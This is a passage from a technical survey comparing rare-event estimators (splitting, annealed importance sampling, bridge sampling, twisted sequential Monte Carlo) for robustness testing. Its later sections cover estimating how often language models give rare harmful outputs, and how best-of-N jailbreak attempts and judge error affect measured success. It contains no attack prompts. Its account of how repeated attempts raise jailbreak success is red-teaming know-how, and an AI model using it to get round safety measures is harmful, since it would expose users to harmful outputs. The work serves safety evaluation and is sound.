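The comparison favours the new method in some respects. It counts a simulation that returns both the score and its gradient as one call. Counting a gradient as two calls, as Tit and colleagues do, would at least double the bridge's calls in the rocket tests but wouldn't change the count for plain Monte Carlo or splitting, which don't use gradients. In the racing tests, the gradients came from a statistical model that takes little compute and was fitted to earlier runs. Splitting had only ten MCMC moves per round, whereas Webb and colleagues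 needed 250 or more for images, although it discarded only a tenth of its samples each round.

The method also risks bias because it trains each flow on the same samples that it then uses for the estimate. Micaletto describes a similar bias in ordinary bridge sampling, when a sampling density is fitted to the draws used for the estimate. That bias grows with dimension and disappears if half the draws are used for fitting and the other half for estimating. For the rockets, a flow with hundreds of hidden units learned a 100-dimensional distribution from 1,000 samples. The measured errors were small, so any such bias must have been small too, but it could be larger for images, which have many more dimensions.

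### BAR and adversarial perturbations

No published work appears to apply BAR or MBAR itself to adversarial perturbations. The case for doing so rests on analogy with molecular simulation and on Sinha and colleagues' bridge sampling method, which they tested on problems involving wind gusts and race tracks.

The method would be easy to add to an existing sampler. The gradient-guided sequential Monte Carlo of Tit and colleagues already computes V for every particle on every rung, and BAR needs nothing else. The likely gain depends on the spacing of the rungs. Take two Gaussians four units apart, put evenly spaced rungs between them with N independent draws on each, and compare the one-sided formula with the geometric bridge:

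| Steps | Relative variance × N, one-sided | Relative variance × N, geometric bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 107 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

With two steps the bridge is 13 times better, but with 16 steps it has almost no advantage. With the bridge, each rung's draws help to estimate two ratios, so the errors of neighbouring ratios are correlated. In a fine ladder, this correlation cancels almost all the benefit of using both samples. Both formulas are then close to path sampling, which Gelman and Meng describe as the limit of infinitely many bridges.

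In the linear example, Tit and colleagues' rule for choosing temperatures gives steps of about 0.325, at which bridging would lower the variance by only about 5%. Larger steps would increase the benefit, but a step of two units leaves an effective sample size of about 2%. Nearly all the particles at the new β would then start as copies of a few survivors, and the Markov chains would have to spread them out again. Bridge sampling reduces the error in the weights but doesn't make the chains move faster.

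## Accuracy, cost and undetected errors compared

The methods described so far all estimate the same small probability, so we can compare them by fixing the accuracy and counting the model calls each one needs. This comparison assumes that every method covers all the successful perturbations. If a method misses some of them, its estimate can be far too low and still look precise.

### Cost at a fixed accuracy

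For a relative error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁶, plain Monte Carlo needs about 10⁸ calls. Splitting with six factors of one tenth needs 5,400 particles per round. The first round uses one call per particle. If each of the other five rounds moves every particle by 100 MCMC steps, the total is

5,400 + 5 × 5,400 × 100 ≈ 2.7 million calls

or about a thirty-seventh of the plain budget. At p = 10⁻³ the order reverses. Splitting then has three factors, 2,700 particles and two rounds of moves, which takes about 540,000 calls, compared with 10⁵ for plain sampling.

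The table adds gradient-guided sequential Monte Carlo on the linear example, with ten moves per stage and two calls per move.

| p | Plain | Splitting, 100 steps | Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 gradient moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 540,000 | about 60,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 2.7 million | about 110,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ | 12 million | about 190,000 |

The last column is optimistic because the linear example has a single flat failure region and a gradient that always points towards that region. Annealed importance sampling on the same ladder, without resampling, would need about 1,200 runs and 440,000 calls at p = 10⁻⁶.

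The computation needed for splitting grows only like log(p)², compared with 1/p for plain sampling, because the number of rounds and the number of particles each grow in proportion to log(1/p). Sinha and colleagues derive the same rates for neural bridge sampling. These rates hold if chains of a fixed length are good enough however rare success becomes. Webb and colleagues found that the rarest successes needed the longest chains, so the computation probably grows faster than log(p)².

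The probability below which splitting beats plain sampling depends on the length of the chains. It is about 10⁻⁴ in the calculation above, but would be about 0.0025 with 10 steps per round and about 5 × 10⁻⁶ with 1,000. On their two-input test, Sinha and colleagues measured a crossover near 10⁻³ for all the adaptive methods, using ten steps per round for splitting. For images, where Webb and colleagues needed 250 steps or more, plain sampling should stay competitive down to about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

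The number of calls also doesn't measure waiting time. Plain draws are independent, so with enough processors they could all run at once. The splitting run at 10⁻⁶ has to make 500 moves in sequence, and extra processors only let it move more particles at once.

How a study counts gradients can change which method is more accurate for a given budget. On the Rocket 2 test, Sinha and colleagues counted a score and its gradient as one call, and neural bridge sampling had a relative mean-square error of 0.0078, against 0.0151 for splitting. If gradients doubled the bridge's calls, the same budget would allow half as many samples, and its error would rise to about 0.0156, removing its advantage. On Rocket 1, where the errors were 0.0102 and 0.0325, the bridge would still be more accurate. Conversely, in the linear test by Tit and colleagues, the gradient-based samplers lost their advantage at large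 budgets when p = 10⁻⁶, but they would have kept an advantage if each gradient had counted as a single call.

### When annealing provably helps

Annealing moves from μ to the target through intermediate distributions. *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants* (Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski, 2023) compares this with moving in a single step. It studies exponential families, whose densities have the form exp(θ·t(x))/Z(θ), where the function t is fixed and the parameters θ vary. The tempered distributions form such a family, with θ = β and t = −V, once μ is included as a fixed factor.

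Let δ be the distance between the first and last parameter. When θ is a single number, let M and L be the smallest and largest variance of t(x) in the family. For a large total number of draws N, the mean-square error of the estimated log Z is

- at least about (4/N) · exp(Mδ²/8) with a single step
- at most (L²/M) · δ²/N with very many small steps.

For two Gaussians of width one whose centres are ten units apart, M = L = 1, so the single-step error is at least 1,000,000/N and the annealed error is at most 100/N. The single-step lower bound applies even to Bennett's method, which Chehab and colleagues call noise-contrastive estimation and prove to be the best choice for any fixed number of steps.

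These results have two limitations in robustness testing. First, they assume exact, independent draws from every intermediate distribution, so they cover the number of draws but not the MCMC steps needed to produce them. Second, V is zero for every success, so as β grows, its variance shrinks towards zero, M approaches zero and the upper bound becomes useless. The theorem therefore supports annealing to a moderate β, after which the tester can measure the share of successes.

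Chehab and colleagues also come close to the limit of π²/N that Gelman and Meng doubted anyone could reach. The ideal path depends on the unknown Z, so they first estimate Z along the usual path and then use it to build a second path from mixtures of the two end distributions. On Gaussians that they could sample exactly, the error hardly grew with the distance between the end distributions.

Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, drop the assumption of exact draws. They analyse a single annealed run in which x follows the gradient of the log density with added noise while the target slowly changes. To get within a relative error ε with a probability of at least 3/4, it is enough to run for a time

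T = 32A/ε²

where A is the action of the path. The action measures how far and how fast the probability mass has to travel. If a Gaussian of fixed width moves five units at constant speed, A is 25, and the bound for a 10% error is 80,000 units of time. The exact answer for this case is about 6,600, so the bound is loose, but it holds for any path with a finite action. A computer has to take finite steps, and Guo and colleagues bound the number of gradient evaluations by a formula whose largest term usually grows like A²/ε⁴. They assume a smooth energy, whereas V has a kink at the edge of the failure region.

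The action can be very large when the target has separate peaks. For two equal Gaussian peaks a distance m apart, Guo and colleagues prove that the usual path has an action of at least a constant times m⁴ exp(m²/40) for large enough m. Going from m = 10 to m = 20 multiplies this expression by nearly 30,000. The action is so large because the intermediate distributions concentrate on one peak for most of the path. Near the end, half of the probability has to move to the other peak, across a gap that chains rarely cross.

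### Failure regions that the chains never find

Guo and colleagues used a two-dimensional mixture of four Gaussians to test how estimates behave when the chains fail, which a bound on running time doesn't cover. Path sampling gave an average of 0.243 times the true Z, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs, and annealed importance sampling gave 0.204, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Both methods had missed some of the peaks, so their estimates were too low by a factor of four or five, even though they varied by less than 1% between runs. Samplers that add noise to the target until it becomes a Gaussian, and then reverse the process, averaged between 0.92 and 1.00, but with much larger standard deviations, from 0.08 to 1.0. For some of these samplers, the proven running time grows exponentially with dimension, so they are not an obvious solution for images.

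Kanjilal and Bect test splitting on a system with two standard normal inputs, which fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first region holds 99% of the total failure probability of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, but near the centre the score improves much faster towards the second region. In a typical run with 500 particles per level, every particle has moved towards the second region by the second level, so the run estimates only that region's probability, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

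The average estimate over 10,000 such runs was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right, because a few very high estimates offset the many low ones. The typical run was off by a factor of 78 (the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale). In *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022), the estimates from 100 splitting runs on a piecewise linear function fell into two groups, with hardly any near the true value.

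We can also compare the spread of these runs with the theoretical error of plain sampling for the same number of calls:

| Particles per level | Average calls | Relative error, splitting | Relative error, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,527 | 290% | 263% |
| 1,000 | 8,428 | 192% | 193% |
| 4,000 | 29,347 | 92% | 103% |

Splitting gained almost nothing here, and its errors are harder to notice. With 4,527 plain draws, about 87% of runs would contain no failure, so the tester would know the sample was too small. A splitting run returns 3 × 10⁻⁷, which looks like a proper measurement.

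Arief and colleagues extend their warning about importance sampling to splitting, because splitting depends on the copied particles mixing well enough to reach every region. Kanjilal and Bect's own method divides the space into sectors around the centre and gives each a separate threshold, so that no direction loses all its particles. With 500 particles, this reduced the typical error from a factor of 78 to about 3 when the sectors separated the two failure regions. When both regions reached into the same sector, the error was a factor of 76. To choose the sectors, the tester therefore needs some idea of where the failures are. Dividing the possible changes to a 784-pixel image by the sign of each pixel's change would create 2⁷⁸⁴ sectors.

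Another option is simulated tempering, in which β is random and changes along with x, so it can go down as well as up. In *Partition Functions from Rao-Blackwellized Tempered Sampling*, Carlson, Stinson and colleagues (2016) estimate partition functions from the share of time such a chain spends at each β. A chain stuck in one region can return to a low β, where it moves freely, and then reach a different region as β rises again. It will still usually miss a region that is too narrow to attract it at low β, like the main peak in Neal's test of annealed importance sampling.

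### Checks and their blind spots

Repeating the run measures the spread of the estimates, which can be small even when all of them are wrong. Upadhya and Sastry (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of Sampling Based Estimators for Evaluating RBMs*, show this on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that assigns an energy to every pattern. Their smallest network had 20 hidden units, so they could add up 2²⁰ terms to get the exact log Z, 230.61. Annealed importance sampling from a uniform starting distribution gave an average of 229.52 over 50 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the estimate of Z was typically about a third of the true value. That average was only 0.26 higher than the one obtained with a tenth as many intermediate distributions.

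Changing the starting distribution did help. When it matched the average brightness of each pixel in the training data, the estimate was 230.62. A robustness tester can do something similar by starting the ladder from another distribution with a known partition function, such as a Gaussian wider than μ. If the two starting distributions give different estimates, at least one estimate is wrong.

Agreement between methods is limited evidence of accuracy, because the methods can share the same error. Path sampling and annealed importance sampling gave similar answers on the four-peak mixture because they followed the same path and missed the same kind of region. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, mention cases in which very different algorithms reported nearly the same value with high confidence and were all far from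 the true value.

A high effective sample size can't rule out that the samples missed a region entirely, as Neal's misleading batch of 100 runs showed. The measured overlap and the error formula of neural bridge sampling can't rule this out either. Sinha and colleagues point out that a single run supplies every quantity in that formula, but the formula assumes that the chains have mixed.

A gap between the forward and reverse estimates is a useful warning, but both can be wrong by the same amount if the reverse runs start from an unrepresentative set of successes. Suppose that successes lie in two regions and that almost every forward run ends in the one with 1% of the success probability. The forward runs then typically estimate p at a hundredth of its true value. Reverse runs that start from the successes the forward runs found also give a hundredth of p, so the two estimates agree.

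Bidirectional Monte Carlo fixes this by starting the reverse runs from an exact draw from the target. Grosse and colleagues use Markov's inequality to turn the two directions into bounds. Forward runs give an unbiased estimate of p that is never negative, so for any a > 1

P(forward estimate > a·p) < 1/a

An estimate of 10⁻⁴ is therefore strong evidence that p is not below 10⁻⁶, since a hundredfold overestimate has a probability of less than 1%. Reverse runs give an unbiased estimate of 1/p, and the same argument yields

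P(reverse estimate < p/a) < 1/a

If the two estimates are close together, p is unlikely to be far from either.

In the two-region example, an exact draw comes from the small region only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the reverse run starts in the region that the forward runs missed and typically gives a much higher estimate, so the tester sees a large gap between the forward and reverse estimates.

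Grosse and colleagues developed the method to compute the probability that a statistical model assigns to a set of data. They get their exact draw by generating the data from the model, and they know of no way to obtain accurate upper bounds for real data. A robustness tester can instead make plain draws from μ until one succeeds, because that first success is an exact draw from the successes. At p = 10⁻⁶ this takes a million calls on average, a hundredth of what a plain estimate with a 10% error needs. At p = 10⁻¹² it would take a trillion, which is not feasible. A success found by an attack or a Markov chain cannot replace the exact draw, because it may come from the wrong region, and the second inequality then no longer holds.

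Test problems with known answers reveal programming errors and slow chains, but Grosse and colleagues warn that small problems may not show how a method performs on hard ones. The linear model, for instance, has only one failure region, so it can't show whether a sampler misses others. A tester could add a failure region of known probability to the network by replacing the score s(x) with max(s(x), v·x − c) for a random unit vector v. The estimate should then rise by about Φ(−c). Even if it does, the sampler could miss a region with a different shape.

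Plain Monte Carlo draws give an upper limit on p that doesn't depend on any Markov chain. If three million draws produce no success, p is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. If a splitting run then gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, the four orders of magnitude between that estimate and the limit depend entirely on the chains having found every important region.

### The methods side by side

The compute figures below are for a relative error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁶, using the linear example and the chain lengths assumed above. The ranges of p are rough and shift lower when the chains need more steps.

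| Method | Quantity estimated | Gradients needed? | Direction of bias | Cost | Main failure | Suitable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | p | No | None | 10⁸ calls | Too few successes | Above about 10⁻⁴ |
| Importance sampling around an attack | p | Usually, for the attack | None on average; most runs low if a region is missed | About 540 draws, plus the attack | Missed regions; unstable weights in high dimension | Any, for small inputs with few failure regions |
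| Path sampling | q-norm or log Z(β) | No, but they help | q-norm low; log Z either way, depending on the grid | About 5,000 tempered draws, each needing several moves | Chain lags behind its target | Below about 10⁻³ |
| Multilevel splitting | p | No | None or slightly high on average; most runs low if chains get trapped | 2.7 million calls | Trapped chains; flat scores | Below about 10⁻⁴ |
| Annealed importance sampling | Z(β) or p | No, but they help | None; its logarithm is low | 440,000 calls | A few runs carry most of the weight | Below about 10⁻³ |
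| Sequential Monte Carlo | Z(β) or p | No, but they help | Almost none; its logarithm is low | 110,000 calls | Resampling removes a region too early | Below about 10⁻³ |
| Bridge sampling and BAR | Ratios of partition functions | Only if the sampler uses them | Either way, and small with many draws | Similar to sequential Monte Carlo; lower if the steps are wide | Neighbouring samples miss the same region | Below about 10⁻³ |

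## Estimating rare failures of language models

Most of the tests so far changed continuous inputs, such as pixels or gusts of wind. A language model's inputs are discrete because it reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It usually samples its outputs at random, and another program often has to judge whether an output counts as a failure.

### Prompts, responses and judges

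The small models in the first tests below have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Tokens are discrete, which rules out Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but a random walk can replace one token at a time. Gradients can still help choose the replacement. Each token can be represented as a one-hot vector, with a one in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the score with respect to this vector gives a linear estimate of how much each replacement would change the score.

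A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the program always takes the most probable token, the response depends only on the prompt, and the tester can draw prompts from a stated distribution μ as before. If the program draws each token at random, the same prompt may produce a million harmless responses and then a harmful one. The tester can then keep the prompt fixed and sample responses from the model's output distribution, which replaces μ.

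Testers can check whether a perturbation fooled a classifier by comparing two logits, but deciding whether a language model's long response is harmful requires reading it. People can't read a hundred million responses, so testers use a second program, called a judge. The judge makes mistakes, which limit how small a probability testers can measure.

### The probability of one output token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced the problem of low probability estimation in a form that needs no judge. Draw a prompt from μ, let the model pick its most probable next token, and estimate how often this is a particular target token. If M_t(x) is the logit of the target token, the score is

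s(x) = M_t(x) − (largest logit among the other tokens)

which is the same margin as for a classifier. They used three transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code. In each distribution, the tokens at different positions are independent.

They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution to get reference probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator had a budget of 65,536 model calls, and plain sampling with that budget would usually never produce the target.

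Two of their estimators use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but changes the token probabilities at each position i:

hᵢ(token) ∝ μᵢ(token) · exp(gᵢ(token)/T)

Here gᵢ is the average gradient of the target logit with respect to that token, and T is a temperature. The average is over prompts drawn from h, which depends on gᵢ, so the method alternates between drawing a batch of prompts and updating gᵢ. The weight μ/h is a product over positions and can be computed exactly.

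ITGIS can miss interactions between tokens, for instance when the target logit is high only if the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles these by sampling whole prompts from

h(x) ∝ μ(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T)

The distribution h is a tempered distribution with 1/T as the inverse temperature and the target logit in place of the missing margin. The Markov chain picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the proposal. The weight now contains the unknown normalising constant of h, which the tester also has to estimate.

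Both samplers must find prompts that produce the target. Wu and Hilton also wanted a method that works when nobody can find such a prompt. Their example is a program that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. We can't feasibly find an input with a given hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash if we treat the output as random.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) aims to estimate how often a language model produces a rare target output. For each of n random prompts, it records the activation vector from which the model computes its logits. After rescaling the space, it splits each vector into a part along a chosen direction and an uncorrelated remainder. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder to form n² synthetic vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target.

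The gain can be large if the parts are independent. In the linear example with p = 10⁻⁶, suppose u·x is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. With 65,536 plain draws, the relative error is about 390%, and recombining the parts of the same draws reduces it to about 37%. If one part had nearly all the variance, recombining would barely reduce the error.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

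p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and many estimates were zero. They therefore passed each method's output through a simple function with three parameters, fitted to the reference probabilities, before scoring it. (They left each target out of the fit when scoring that target.)

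Both importance samplers did better than QLD, which did better than fitting a Gaussian to the score. The Gaussian fit was barely better than always reporting the best constant. ITGIS was the better sampler on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models are less linear.

### A re-evaluation without the fitted correction

Someone testing a real model has no reference probabilities with which to fit a correction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and prompt distributions, using the uncorrected estimates. For the rarest targets, the importance samplers often found no successful prompt and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. Its two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent,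 and language model activations have heavy tails and a few dimensions with extreme values.

Parulekar and Liu added an estimator that runs multilevel splitting on activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution to the activations from random prompts and draws 2,000 vectors from it. It then raises the threshold on the target's margin in stages, running 900 Markov chain steps at each level. The chain uses gradients of the fitted distribution, which is possible because activations are continuous.

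To score estimates of zero, they replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with

p^(c−2) ∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^c dt

where the integral runs between p and p̂. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero. With c = 1.5, the loss treats an estimate that is ten times too low almost the same as one that is ten times too high. With c = 2, it is close to the Itakura–Saito loss and punishes underestimates much more.

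The table gives the average loss for the four-layer model at c = 1.5. A target whose estimate is off by a factor of 100 in either direction adds about 16.

| Reference probability | QLD | Splitting on activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 44.7 | 12.3 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 33.5 | 20.5 |
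| Above 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 | 30.7 |

Splitting is better for rare targets and QLD for the more common ones, but neither is accurate. An estimator that was wrong by a factor of about 126 on every target would have a loss of 18.6, although a few very large errors could also produce that loss.

With c = 2, the ranking changes, and QLD has the lowest average loss on all three models because it rarely underestimates. On the four-layer model, its loss is 857, against 4,547 for splitting, 279,000 for MHIS and 538,000 for ITGIS. The importance samplers' losses depend heavily on ε. At the value used here, a single estimate of zero for a true probability of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of about 300,000, so their averages mostly reflect how often they returned zero.

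The comparison therefore shows that testers can't rely on Wu and Hilton's ranking in practice, because it depended on a correction that they can't make. It doesn't show which method is best overall. An auditor who is more worried about missing a danger might prefer QLD, and one who is more worried about false alarms might prefer splitting, though it takes 300 to 400 times as long per target.

Splitting on activations also has a source of error that splitting on images doesn't, because it estimates a tail of the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any prompt. When Parulekar and Liu replaced the Student-t with a Gaussian in a small test on hexadecimal strings, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 8% for their usual setting. Repeating a run doesn't reveal such errors. Five runs on the same target typically differed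 by no more than 0.1 orders of magnitude, while errors on different targets had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

The reference probabilities are uncertain too. At p = 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts contain about four successes, which gives the reference a relative error of 48%. This is small compared with the estimators' errors, but it matters when comparing two estimators with similar errors. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest successes, splitting no longer had a consistent lead over QLD in the overall average at c = 1.5.

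### Splitting on a judge's embeddings

*SCARCE* estimates how often a model gives harmful responses in conversation. A single output token is a more convenient target, but a developer worried about one token could block it. Splitting needs a score that rises gradually towards failure, and no obvious one exists for harmful text. *SCARCE* derives its score from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It converts Llama Guard's internal activations into an embedding of 64 numbers and measures how far the embedding lies along the direction in which the data vary most.

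A high score doesn't always mean that the judge would call the response unsafe. Let T be the event that it does, and let A be the event that the score exceeds some cut-off. Precision is the share of A that belongs to T, and recall is the share of T that belongs to A. Both P(A) · precision and P(T) · recall are the probability that A and T happen together, so

P(T) = P(A) · precision/recall

Splitting gives an estimate of P(A), and labelled conversations give estimates of precision and recall. For example, a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% give a correction factor of 0.60/0.75 = 0.8.

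The test assumes that a fraction η of users try to get harmful responses and that other users never get them. If these attempts succeed 5% to 25% of the time at a given point in the conversation, the overall rate at η = 0.001 is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Across five points in the conversation and values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average.

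This doesn't show that the estimates are accurate to 2.6%, because the reference rates come from about 2,000 cases and their uncertainty intervals extend 27.9% to either side on average. If the reference is 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ and the estimate is 1.026 × 10⁻⁴, a true rate of 0.72 × 10⁻⁴ is still compatible with the reference and would make the estimate 42% too high.

The estimate also agrees with the reference partly by construction. If the precision, the recall and the reference all come from the same conversations, the formula returns the reference exactly, apart from the error in P(A). The correction does matter, though. On conversations from a different kind of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.93% after refitting it.

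The underlying event wasn't rare either. The attempts succeeded at least 5% of the time, a rate that plain sampling can measure to within 10% using about 1,900 conversations. Multiplying by η made the result small. In a separate test on MNIST digits, the average success probability was 0.4%, which plain sampling can also measure easily. The method may work for much rarer events, but these tests don't show that it does.

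*SCARCE* has a guarantee that holds even if the tester stops the run early. The probability that the running estimate ever exceeds the true value by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, for example, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever being more than 20 times too high. The guarantee assumes that no level's estimate is too high on average. The more important limitation is that it does not cover estimates that are too low, which are the dangerous ones in a safety test and the usual result when Markov chains get stuck.

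### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

When the prompt is fixed and the response is random, the partition function is a sum over responses. Let y be a response of L tokens, μ(y) its probability under the model, and φ(y) a weight that is large for unwanted responses. Then

Z = Σ μ(y) φ(y)

If φ is one for an unwanted response and zero otherwise, Z is the success probability p.

One way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to generate responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and reweight them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, which according to Parulekar and Liu needs far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. The weight of a response is the product of one factor per token, so long responses can cause the same problem as images with many pixels. If each factor has a mean square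 of 1.01, the weight of a 500-token response has a mean square of about 145.

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem by resampling K unfinished responses as they grow, token by token. This requires a way to tell which of them are promising. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use learned functions called twists. The twist ψ_t scores the first t tokens of a response by how likely they are to lead to an unwanted ending. If the sampler draws the next token from a distribution h, the weight at that step is

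w_t = [μ(y_t | earlier tokens) · ψ_t] / [h(y_t | earlier tokens) · ψ_{t−1}]

with ψ₀ = 1 and the last twist equal to φ. When we multiply the weights for a whole response, the twists in between cancel and leave μφ/h, the ordinary importance weight. The estimate of Z is the product over all steps of the average weight at that step. It is unbiased whatever the twists are, but bad twists give it a large variance.

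A small example shows what a good twist does. Suppose that a response starts with token B 1% of the time and otherwise with token A. After B, 5% of responses turn out badly, and after A, 0.01% do. The total probability is

p = 0.01 · 0.05 + 0.99 · 0.0001 = 0.0006

Of a thousand plain responses, about ten would start with B, and most likely none would be bad. The ideal twist is the probability of a bad ending, so ψ₁ is 0.05 after B and 0.0001 after A. Sampling the first token in proportion to μψ₁ picks B about 83% of the time. With ideal twists at every later token too, every response would be bad and have weight p, so one response would give p exactly.

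The ideal twists are unavailable in practice. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score before the first token is p itself, so computing the score requires solving the original problem. Learning it from examples is also difficult, because ordinary sampling produces only about one failure per 1/p responses. The paper therefore uses a substitute score that need not estimate the probability or rank all responses perfectly.

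Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, present a method that requires no training. It samples every token from the original model and periodically shifts the sampling budget to partial outputs that look more likely to end in failure. When it copies a partial output, it divides the weight among the copies, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Each copy then continues with newly sampled tokens, as with simulated flights, so the method needs no Markov chain. Liu and colleagues report that it is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

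Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also gives bounds on log Z. Let Ẑ be the estimate from one run. As before, its logarithm is too low on average:

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z

For the upper bound, the tester includes one exact draw from the target, which is the distribution proportional to μφ, among the K responses and keeps it through every round of resampling. Each possible run then becomes more or less probable by a factor of Ẑ/Z. Under these new probabilities the average of 1/Ẑ is 1/Z, and Jensen's inequality gives

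log Z ≤ E*[log Ẑ]

where the star marks runs that contain the exact draw. As in bidirectional Monte Carlo, that draw is hard to get when failures are rare.

If φ takes only the values zero and one, and a run can end without any unwanted response, the lower bound is minus infinity. Such a run gives an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, which makes the expected logarithm minus infinity too. The smooth weight exp(−βV) avoids this, but Z is then Z(β), which is at least p, so only the upper bound still applies to log p.

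### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

Sometimes the tester wants to know how many harmful requests a model will eventually answer if somebody keeps trying. Let θ be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. After N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. Averaged over requests, this is

R(N) = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^N]

The expectation has the form of a partition function, because (1 − θ)^N = exp(−N · V) with V = −log(1 − θ). The number of attempts N acts as the inverse temperature, so the requests with the smallest θ dominate the average as N grows.

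A small test is least informative about requests that rarely succeed. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability θ = 0.003. There is a 74% chance that a hundred attempts all fail. A tester who then estimates θ as zero will predict that the request never succeeds, even though a thousand attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between zero and one. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). The expectation then has a closed form, and for large N it gives

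R(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The parameter a controls how fast the remaining requests give way. Feng and colleagues fit a and b to the number of successes for each request, which takes account of the noise in small counts. Their preferred estimator uses only a, and starts from the rate observed after n attempts:

R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n/N)^a

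If 75% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.25 · 0.1^0.4, or 90%.

The Beta method was tested on 159 harmful requests with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges, using 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations. From 100 attempts, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate directly gave an average error of 12.04 points. The Beta method's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. The single-attempt success rate was a poor guide to the rate over many attempts. Against one model, an attack method that started out behind another had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

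The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations. The other three seemed to have two peaks, with more requests that almost always or almost never succeed than the fitted distribution predicts. A Beta distribution also assumes that no request has θ exactly zero, so the predicted R(N) always approaches 100% as N grows. If a model never answers some of the requests, the formula will overestimate R(N) at large enough N. The tests extrapolate by a factor of ten, so they give little support for extrapolating from a hundred attempts to a million.

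### False positives and repeated attempts

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Let f be the false-positive rate, the probability that the judge calls a harmless response a success. If its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of f = 1% and K = 50, for which a model that never gave a harmful response would appear to fail on 39.5% of requests. At 1,000 attempts, even a judge with f = 0.1% would produce a false success on 63% of requests. The real figures may be lower, because a judge's mistakes may be concentrated on the same few requests.

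Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open model with seven billion parameters, 50 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses to each, at an ordinary temperature and with the wording unchanged. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a larger language model with detailed instructions. An informal review by hand put it at about 42%. With a single response per request, the share was 0% according to all three automatic judges. Repeated sampling therefore seems to uncover real failures, but more than half of the 100% figure comes from the choice of judge.

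Judge error also limits the measurement of a single small probability. If the judge recognises a share r of real failures, it reports success at a rate of

r · p + f · (1 − p)

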